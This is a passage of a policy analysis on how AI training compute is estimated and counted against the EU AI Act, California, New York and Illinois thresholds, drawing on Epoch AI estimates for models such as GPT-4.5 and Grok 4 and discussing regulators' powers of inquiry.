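| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The model's training compute cost more than $100 million | Both conditions necessary |
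| New York RAISE Act, first version | The developer spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Both conditions necessary |
| Illinois SB 3444, a separate bill | The model's compute cost exceeds $100 million | Either condition sufficient |
| California SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | The developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Not necessary for coverage, but adds duties |

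When a law requires a model to meet both a compute and a cost condition, an error in the compute estimate may not affect whether the model is covered. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip hours, which cost $100 million at $1.42 an hour. If the market price were $1.20, a model would not meet SB 1047's cost condition until its training used about 1.19 × 10^26 operations, so a developer slightly above 10^26 would not be covered.

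Illinois SB 3444 joins its compute and cost conditions with "or", so a model below the compute threshold can still be covered because of its cost. At $2 per chip hour, training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations costs about $126 million, so it would be a frontier model under the bill whatever the error in its compute estimate.

Low utilisation has opposite effects on the two conditions because it reduces the number of operations a cluster performs in a month but increases the cost of each one. A developer that overestimates its utilisation will therefore overestimate the compute it calculates from chip hours, but its estimate of what those hours cost will still be correct.

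Revenue is much easier to establish than either quantity, because companies already keep accounts. It determines how much a wrong compute estimate matters, though not whether the three enacted laws apply. Suppose two developers, one with annual revenue of $50 million and the other with $2 billion, each report 9 × 10^25 operations for a model that used 1.05 × 10^26. In New York, both would fail to publish a required transparency report for the model. The larger company would also fail to publish its safety protocols as required, and in Illinois it would miss the annual independent audit required only of large frontier developers.

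The small developer can therefore treat a borderline model as covered with fairly little added burden. The large developer has more reason to make an accurate estimate, unless it has already trained another model clearly above 10^26. In that case it is a large frontier developer anyway, and the estimate affects only the duties tied to the new model.

Illinois' audits are unlikely to catch a company that wrongly concludes all its models are below the threshold, because a company that doesn't consider itself a frontier developer has no reason to commission an audit.

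### The same model under EU and California rules

Suppose a developer trains a language model and publishes none of its synthetic data. During reinforcement learning, the model generates twice as much text as it trains on, using 8-bit integer arithmetic. The developer also recomputes some activations during pre-training.

| Computation | Operations | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, without recomputation | 7.8 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
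| Recomputing activations | 8 × 10^24 | Excluded | Unclear |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Probably excluded |
| Reinforcement learning: training | 9 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 6 × 10^24 | Excluded, because it uses integers | Counts |
| Total | | 1.02 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^25, or 1.01 × 10^26 with recomputation |

The largest difference comes from the synthetic data. Recital 111 of the AI Act explicitly includes it, while SB 53 refers to the original training run and later modifications. Generating data before the model exists is hard to describe as either. If California counted it, along with recomputation, the total would be 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP.

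The AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so, taken literally, it lets a developer lower its EU total by generating answers with integer arithmetic. The developer's California total would stay the same because integer operations count there too.

The model is about ten times above the EU threshold under any of these rules, so the different totals don't change its status there, but they might in California. The developer could report 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to the European Commission, rounded to two significant figures, and still claim that the model is below California's threshold because its total there is 9.3 × 10^25. Both figures could be correct, but a California official who saw only the EU notification might reasonably doubt that claim. The developer should therefore keep a separate record of each type of computation, including its number format, rather than a single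 total.

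## Estimating models whose developers disclose nothing

Developers of leading closed models usually publish no parameter count, token count or chip hours. To judge whether such a model exceeds a threshold, outsiders have to work from press reports, satellite images, prices and test scores. A regulator looking for an unreported model starts from the same evidence, although it can later use its legal powers to ask the developer.

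To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies with enough chips to train one, as well as the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It also searched leaderboards for any language model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models it placed at or above 10^25 FLOP. This search can't find a model that a company has not released.

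Estimating compute from benchmark scores also works badly for video models, which have no standard benchmarks. Meta's Movie Gen used slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's Sora used more because users preferred it and OpenAI had more chips. This inference is weak. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending gives Sora Turbo, a version of the same model, a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

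### Cluster size and dates

An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a developer used and for how long can make a rough estimate of total compute with the hardware-based method. Epoch AI has such evidence for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. It estimated the cluster size from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and another analyst's figure. The low and high values for the first two inputs below are Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles, and the utilisation values are its typical range for large runs.

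| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Utilisation, 16-bit | 30% | 50% |
| Total | 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are independent, the central estimate is about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with an 80% chance that the true total lies between 1.4 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26. This assumes the whole cluster was used for GPT-4.5 throughout the period, so the real figure could be lower.

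Satellite images can help an analyst estimate a site's power capacity, though they don't show its chips. The analyst can then estimate how many chips the site could hold by reversing a formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database. The formula multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, so a 700-watt H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts. For Grok 4, Epoch AI used factors of 2.03 and 1.2, which give about 1.7 kilowatts per chip. A 300-megawatt site could hold about 218,000 H100s by the first calculation and 176,000 by the second.

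A developer's total spending on compute is a poor guide to any one model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. At $2 an hour, this would buy 2.5 billion H100 hours, but the middle of the ranges for GPT-4.5 implies only about 185 million hours, or 7%. Assuming that all the money went into GPT-4.5 would overestimate its training compute more than tenfold.

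Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes newer estimates of how much compute the five largest developers use. These estimates include compute used for research and for answering users, so they give only an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used to train one model.

### Costs, prices and speed

Developers sometimes disclose a model's cost but not its compute. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to a statement published by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. At $2 per H100 hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million pays for 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the model's compute at 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, all of it above the EU threshold, so even a vague statement can be enough to determine a model's status under one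 law.

The price of using a model gives some indication of its size, because a model with more active parameters costs more to run. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, starts from guesses of 650 billion active parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Mythos 5. It uses these guesses to calculate the cost of producing a token, then compares that cost with Anthropic's prices to get gross margins of 83–89%. According to the post, these margins are consistent with claims by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

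This gives only a rough estimate of the models' sizes. If both models cost twice as much per token to run, the margins would still be 66–78%, which is plausible for a software company.

The speed at which a model generates text can put an upper limit on its number of active parameters. Chips have to read those parameters from memory to produce a token. If the chips can read 20 terabytes a second and the model generates 100 tokens a second for one user, they can read at most 200 gigabytes per token, which is 200 billion parameters at 8 bits each or 400 billion at 4 bits. But an outsider rarely knows how many chips serve a request, and some systems produce several tokens each time they read the parameters.

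Both methods estimate only the number of parameters. The outsider still has to guess the number of training tokens, and any error in that guess carries over in full to the compute estimate.

### Benchmark scores

When even these clues are missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. Its final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

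Estimating compute from a test score is least precise near the top of the curve relating the two. Suppose ten times as much compute raises a score from 50% to 73%. On that curve, an improvement from 50% to 52% corresponds to 20% more compute, but one from 90% to 92% corresponds to 76% more. Near the top, a few lucky answers can therefore shift the estimate considerably.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0:

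| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate from benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 8B, without the other Llama 3 models | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 70B, without the other Llama 3 models | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
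| Llama 3 405B, without the other Llama 3 models | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

In two of the seven tests, the estimate was above the EU threshold when the model's actual training compute was below it. Seven tests is a small sample, but both models were within a factor of two of the threshold, where a regulator would most want the method to work.

For GPT-4.5, the benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. The central estimate from chips and training time is four times as large, which puts the model above the threshold. The chip-based estimate is probably better, since Epoch AI says it has more evidence about the cluster and the training duration than about the number of operations.

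### Confidence grades and the 30% margin

Epoch AI grades its confidence in each entry in its database and defines each grade by a 90% confidence interval. The last column below compares these intervals with the 30% error that the EU guidelines allow providers. The comparison assumes that errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale and fill the whole interval.

| Grade | Error factor | Typical evidence | Interval around an estimate of 10^25 | Chance of being within 30% |
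|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Everything reported, or only utilisation guessed | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Likely | 10 | Number format also unknown | 10^24 to 10^26 | 17% |
| Speculative | 31 | Training time and hardware guessed | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | 12% |

An entry in the best category would therefore have about a one in three chance of meeting the EU standard. This estimate is somewhat unfair to Epoch AI, because the category also includes totals that developers reported directly, which have almost no error. The grade also describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade indicates.

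An outsider doesn't need an estimate accurate to within 30% if the model is far from the threshold. An estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP with an error factor of three is enough to place a model above 10^25 FLOP with good confidence. A speculative estimate would have to exceed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to support the same conclusion.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Its documentation gives this as an example of a "speculative" estimate, because the figures for chips and training time come from secondhand reports. Taken literally, that grade implies an error factor of 31, which leaves about a 36% chance that GPT-4 is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI nevertheless includes GPT-4 in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, where it labels the estimate "low-precision" rather than "speculative". An error factor of 31 is probably too pessimistic for GPT-4, but a regulator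 couldn't cite the database as proof that the model is above the threshold.

### GPT-5

Each of OpenAI's GPT generations had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Extending this trend from GPT-4 would have given an estimate of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, released only months earlier.

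According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which is everything after it. New reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning then made post-training so effective that a model needed only about a tenth of the pre-training compute for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques can match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, which was under pressure from competitors, lacked the time and the compute for the experiments needed to apply these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

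Epoch AI gives no total for GPT-5, but a range can be inferred from its argument. If GPT-4.5 used 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 used less than that, and a tenfold saving would put it at 2.6 × 10^25. GPT-5 would then exceed the EU threshold but could fall on either side of 10^26. If the benchmark-based figure for GPT-4.5 is used instead, a tenfold saving gives 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

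The legal total could also be higher than any estimate of this kind. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and mentions that a larger model might have generated synthetic data for a smaller one. If OpenAI generated data this way for GPT-5 and kept it private, the compute used to generate it would count toward the EU total.

### Why performance has become a weaker guide

The same change in training makes estimates from benchmark scores less reliable. A curve fitted to older models would put the $22 million model in Epoch AI's illustration at the same compute as the $202 million one, about nine times too high. Reasoning models also do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Epoch AI therefore doesn't use the method for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

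Ordinary improvements in algorithms and data have a similar effect. Epoch AI made no benchmark-based estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google released it later than the comparison models, and it probably needed less compute to reach the same scores.

Any correction for all this would soon be out of date. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million of post-training in its example would grow to $20 million in four months, raising the total from $22 million to $40 million with no change in pre-training.

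A large training run doesn't guarantee high scores. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. A regulator that ranked models by coding ability could therefore investigate the wrong company.

### Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, took 246 million H100 hours to train. It started from what it knew about Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that many hours would give 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the total would be 2.6 × 10^26 at 30% utilisation and 4.4 × 10^26 at 50%.

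The total in Epoch AI's summary is higher, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching it in 246 million hours would require either some use of 8-bit arithmetic or 57% utilisation, which is above Epoch AI's typical range.

The amount of reinforcement learning is another uncertainty. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute for this stage of Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The effect on Grok 4's total depends on how much compute Grok 3's reinforcement learning used. Epoch AI puts Grok 3's total at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose pre-training compute stayed the same. If reinforcement learning made up 1% of Grok 3's total, Grok 4's total would be 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. If it made up 10%, Grok 4's total would be 8.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

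The size of xAI's cluster offers a weak check. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put the company's first Colossus site at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 newer chips. The 200,000 chips could supply the estimated 246 million chip-hours in 51 days, so the estimate is feasible. Epoch AI calculated the cost from rental prices and from the price of the hardware plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. This agreement doesn't confirm the estimate of the training resources, because both calculations use it.

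Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are often vague. Even so, the estimate would have to be five times too high for Grok 4's actual compute to be as low as the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and fifty times too high for it to be as low as the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### The closed models of 2026

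In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so it had published no higher estimate for any of that year's models. Some may well have used more compute.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that 100,000 of his company's GPUs trained OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to PC Gamer, but the type of chip and the training duration are unknown. Training for 60 days on H100s at 30% utilisation would use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, while 120 days on GB300s at 50% would use 1.2 × 10^27. Heavy reinforcement learning could push utilisation below 30%, and the total could then be under 10^26. The chip count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether Astra used more compute than Grok 4.

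A similar calculation for Anthropic's models uses the guessed parameter counts and an assumed 15 to 30 trillion training tokens per model, neither of which comes from Anthropic. It estimates pre-training compute at 5.9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4.8, and twice that for Mythos 5.

### The Commission's powers of inquiry

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, so it doesn't have to rely on outside estimates. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that don't comply with these requests. The scientific panel can also alert the Commission if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. An outside estimate can therefore be useful without proving that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because a plausible suspicion is enough to justify a request.

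Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include the computational resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can check these figures against one another. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4, an H100 and its share of the site's other power use draw about 1.3 kilowatts on average during training. A provider that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation should therefore have used about 8 gigawatt-hours. If it reports 16, the Commission has reason to ask what the additional chip-hours were used for. But Annex XI lets providers calculate unknown energy consumption from their computing resources, and the two figures would then agree automatically.

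If the provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission could confirm the number of parameters from the model's files, but it would need the training logs to confirm the number of training tokens.

### Comparing the provider's own figures

The Commission can ask for the inputs to both estimation methods. In the 23-model comparison, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so only a much larger gap would suggest a mistake, such as counting the inactive parameters of a mixture-of-experts model.

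The comparison can't reveal a training stage that the provider left out of both calculations. Suppose the provider used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and reported only pre-training. The reported chip hours and token count would both give 8 × 10^24. To find the omitted stage, the Commission would have to request records of everything the cluster did during the period, which Article 91 seems broad enough to allow.

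### Cloud records and cluster registers

A cloud company's records could reveal chip hours that a developer has not declared, and Erben and colleagues also see these records as a possible check. For example, a declared total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 5.6 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation. If the cloud company billed 12 million hours, the developer could have performed up to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation.

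A developer's computing bills may include hours spent on experiments, other models or answering users. GPT-4.5's training run used only a small part of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so a large developer's bills will nearly always include far more hours than one model needed. Bills are more informative for a small company that trains one model at a time.

Article 91 covers providers of AI models, so the Commission can use it to request invoices from a developer, but not records from a company that only rents out chips. To get records directly from the cloud company, the Commission would need the company's cooperation or a new law.

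A register of large clusters could help find a developer that has declared nothing. Epoch AI's public database covers more than 500 clusters, but a register for the EU threshold would have to include quite small ones. About 5,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in two months at 40% utilisation, and they need less than 9 megawatts, about 3% of the power of xAI's first Colossus site. Performing 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes ten times as many chips, which are much harder to overlook.

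A register of clusters shows how much compute each one could supply, but not which models it trained. It would also need a law requiring owners to report their clusters, as the US Commerce Department's withdrawn proposal would have done. The EU could require this of data centres on its territory, but many models sold there are trained on clusters elsewhere.

### Suspiciously good performance

If a model performs much better than others with the same declared compute, its developer may have understated the total. Anyone can make this comparison for a public model, but the AI Office would need access under Article 92 for a model that outsiders can't test.

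The check can detect only very large errors. Epoch AI's benchmark method estimated DeepSeek-V2's training compute at 4.6 times the known figure, so a regulator that treated a fivefold gap as suspicious would have come close to wrongly accusing DeepSeek of misreporting. The normal gap is probably even larger for reasoning models. The check would not catch a developer that used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24.

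### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about things missing from the documents a regulator receives, such as an undeclared training run, a stage that managers chose to omit or a second set of logs. Unlike benchmark scores, this information can expose even a small deliberate misstatement. For example, a message giving an internal estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP when the company declared 9 × 10^24 would be enough for a targeted request under Article 91.

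Employees need legal protection to take that risk. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, so an employer covered by the directive may not retaliate against someone who properly reports a breach. This protection is much less certain for an engineer working in California for an American company.

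## How many models the error can move across a threshold

Estimation errors matter more when more models lie close to a legal threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it gave a compute figure for 25 of them. The counts below use those 25 figures, which are more than a year old. Developers have released many large models since, so the counts are a better guide to the share of models near a threshold than to the current total.

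| Distance from the threshold | At or above 10^25 | Below 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Within a factor of two | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Within a factor of three | 14 | 9 | 1 |

Each row includes the models in the rows above it. The list starts at 10^25 FLOP, so it leaves out models just below the EU threshold. Two of these are Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25. They bring the number of models within 30% of the threshold to at least eight. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but couldn't confidently rule out.

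The estimates for the six models just above the threshold show how little it would take to move some of them:

- Inflection-2 is at 1.0 × 10^25 because its developer announced that figure. The AI Act's presumption needs more than 10^25, so the rounded number doesn't settle the model's status.
- Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, according to its developer. With Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch AI raised it to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperforms Inflection-2 and so presumably used at least as much.
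- Mistral Large is at 1.1 × 10^25, which Epoch AI calculated from the training cost and a cloud company's rental price. If Mistral paid 15% more per chip hour than that price, the total is below the threshold.
- Pangu Ultra and Aramco Metabrain are at 1.1 × 10^25 and GLM-4 is at 1.2 × 10^25, all from parameters and tokens.

The eight models without a compute figure include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI is fairly sure they exceed 10^25 FLOP but can't say by how much, so any of them could be close to 10^26.

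### From errors in single models to errors in the count

A model near the threshold may still be classified correctly. If the 25 figures are unbiased estimates with independent errors, each model has some chance of belonging on the other side, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of misclassified models.

| Error in each estimate | Wrong side of 10^25 | Wrong side of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
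| Typically 15% | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Typically 30% | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Within a factor of three, 90% of the time | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The last row is the accuracy that Epoch AI claims for its most reliable records. The calculation leaves out models with estimates below 10^25 FLOP, though some of them actually used more than that.

Halving the typical error from 30% to 15% reduces the expected number of misclassified models by only about 0.5, because the two Inflection models are almost exactly on the threshold. Each has about a 50% chance of being misclassified at either error level.

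Independent errors also partly cancel out in the total number of models counted above the threshold. If errors place two models wrongly below the threshold and two others wrongly above it, the Commission still supervises the right number of models, but two of them are the wrong ones.

A counting rule that applies to every provider has a larger effect than a typical estimation error because it moves all the models in the same direction. If every provider could leave out 20% of its compute, all six models just above 10^25 would drop below it, more than three times the number misclassified by a typical error of 15%. If providers had instead reported only pre-training compute and then had to add post-training compute in DeepSeek-R1's proportions, every total would rise by a quarter. Qwen-2.5 72B would reach 9.9 × 10^24, still 1% below the threshold.

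### Forecasts of the number of models

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced roughly two models per month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024. At that pace, the number of such models would grow from 33 in mid-2025 to about 117 by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that the pace will increase. They used Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 to model how training compute is distributed across releases, then simulated future releases and counted those above each threshold. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The simple extrapolation, which assumes a constant pace, gives 117 models above 10^25, near the bottom of the first interval.

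Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar method. It projects the largest training run of each year from investment, chip performance per dollar and training duration. It then spreads the other models below that run according to the historical pattern and counts how many exceed a threshold. Three scenarios give very different numbers for 10^26:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | Total above 10^26 by 2027 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
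|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

The median scenario has 80 models above 10^26 by 2028, so the count would probably reach about 140 a year later, near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. The two forecasts aren't independent, since both rely on Epoch AI's data on notable models.

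Notable models are those that set a new record on a benchmark, attract many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or have historical importance. Nearly all of the largest models qualify, but many smaller ones don't. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable, and 84 of those had a compute estimate. Epoch AI therefore warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run, as 10^25 FLOP may well be by 2028.

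The definition of a model also affects the count. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A regulator that counted each version separately would get a higher number.

### What has happened since

In the median scenario, ten models exceeded 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. By July 2025, Epoch AI had central estimates above that figure for Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. GPT-4.5 would be a fourth if its total is calculated from chips and training time. Leading developers disclose so little that outsiders can't say with confidence whether six more followed in the next six months.

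The largest known run has fallen behind the projection. In the median scenario, the compute for the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Starting from Grok 3 in February 2025, that growth would give about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The largest run known to Epoch AI at that point was still Grok 4, at about a tenth of that. Under the projection, the first models above 10^27 FLOP would also appear about a year after the first above 10^26.

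Some of the missing compute probably went into experiments, which neither forecast counts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, so larger runs may have taken place in 2026 without published figures.

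The forecasts are far less certain than the estimates for individual models. Errors in the individual estimates misclassify two to four of the 25 listed models, while Epoch AI's scenarios for 2027 differ by a factor of eight. For a regulator deciding how many staff to hire, the pace of investment matters much more than hardware utilisation or attention compute.

### Does a 30% error matter?

Heim and Koessler argue against worrying about measurement details because training compute grows so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of about five each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, a 30% error equals about two months of growth. On this view, a threshold is meant to separate models that differ by orders of magnitude, and worrying about a 30% error misunderstands that purpose.

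The objection is that legal duties don't come in orders of magnitude, because they change at a single number.

For the largest models, the mid-2025 figures support the first view. Grok 3 is at 46 times the EU threshold, so even a tenfold error wouldn't have changed its status. GPT-4, the smallest OpenAI model with a figure, is at about twice the threshold. The six models within 30% of the threshold came from Inflection, Mistral, Huawei, Zhipu AI and the oil company Aramco, and none came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

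The growth argument is much weaker for these companies because the fivefold rate describes the leading models as a group. If xAI builds a larger cluster, that doesn't move a firm that has trained one model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP any closer to 10^25.

The fivefold annual growth rate also looks less dependable than it did. If the largest known training run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but no larger run was publicly known by then.

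In Epoch AI's median scenario, 50 notable models pass 10^26 FLOP during 2027, or about four a month. If a flawed counting convention made every total 30% too low, models would be counted about two months late, and roughly eight would be missing from the count at any time.

The law uses one compute threshold both to cover the most powerful models and to decide which smaller developers have the same duties as OpenAI. Precision matters mainly for the second purpose.

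### Aiming just below the threshold

A developer already close to the threshold can stay below it with little loss of performance. In the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found, a language model's prediction error is proportional to training compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore increase the error by only about half a per cent. Few users would notice, and the developer would avoid the presumption of high-impact capabilities. For a model the size of Grok 3, getting below 10^25 FLOP would raise the error by about a fifth, a serious loss for a company competing at the frontier.

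The incentive is therefore strongest where it is hardest to tell from the estimates whether a model is over the threshold. A developer could reduce its estimate without training less, either by publishing its synthetic data or by choosing the estimation method that gives the lower figure.

If many developers kept their training compute below the threshold to avoid it, unusually many models would fall just below 10^25 FLOP, with a gap just above it. The mid-2025 list shows no such gap, since the range from 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP contains six models, as many as any other range of the same relative width. This is weak evidence that developers don't avoid the threshold, because at least four of the six appeared before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and none had to comply before August 2025.

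A similar list for models released from 2026 onward would be a better test, although outside estimates with an error factor of three would make any gap harder to see. The Commission's own records wouldn't be enough either, because only providers above the threshold have to send it their figures. It therefore can't tell whether models are clustering at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Raising the threshold to 10^26

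Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have reduced the number of covered models on the mid-2025 list from 25 to two, excluding the eight without figures. None of the 25 was within 30% of 10^26, so the change would have removed almost all doubt about borderline cases at the time.

The remaining doubt would have concerned more important models. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4 was probably trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the two estimates for GPT-4.5 fall on opposite sides of 10^26. Both developers know their own totals, but a regulator would have found these harder to check from outside than the total for Pangu Ultra, which can be calculated directly from what its developers published.

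A higher threshold could also cover one model and exclude another of similar ability. Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any model before it, yet Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be covered, but GPT-5 might not be if it used about a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute.

Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have reduced the number of borderline cases for only a few years, until more developers reached that scale. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030 and somewhat more than 100 exceed 10^27, which leaves about 130 in between. If these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 15 will be less than 30% above the threshold, and probably at least as many will be just below it.

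### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms make it hard for a fixed threshold to keep matching a given level of capability. By mid-2025, the EU threshold covered more than 20 models. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing it regularly and adjusting it.

A relative threshold would adjust automatically as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas a fixed threshold captures more models each year than the last. The exact number is uncertain, since the historical median in Epoch AI's data is only three such models a year, but a relative threshold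 would keep a regulator's workload steadier.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would do little to reduce the number of borderline cases. The largest run in mid-2025 was Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the 25 models are above that figure, and eight are within 30% of it, three above and five below. These eight include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, none of which is near the fixed EU threshold.

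The threshold would also inherit any error in the estimate for the largest run:

| Actual compute for Grok 3 | Threshold | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% lower than estimated | 3.2 × 10^25 | 11 |
| As estimated | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 30% higher than estimated | 6.0 × 10^25 | 3 |

So an error in xAI's figure would determine whether Anthropic and Google had duties for their models. A provider planning a run couldn't work out its status without knowing how much compute a competitor had used, and the competitor might change the threshold mid-run by releasing a larger model. A regulator could limit such changes by setting the threshold once a year, but it would first need a reliable figure for the largest run.

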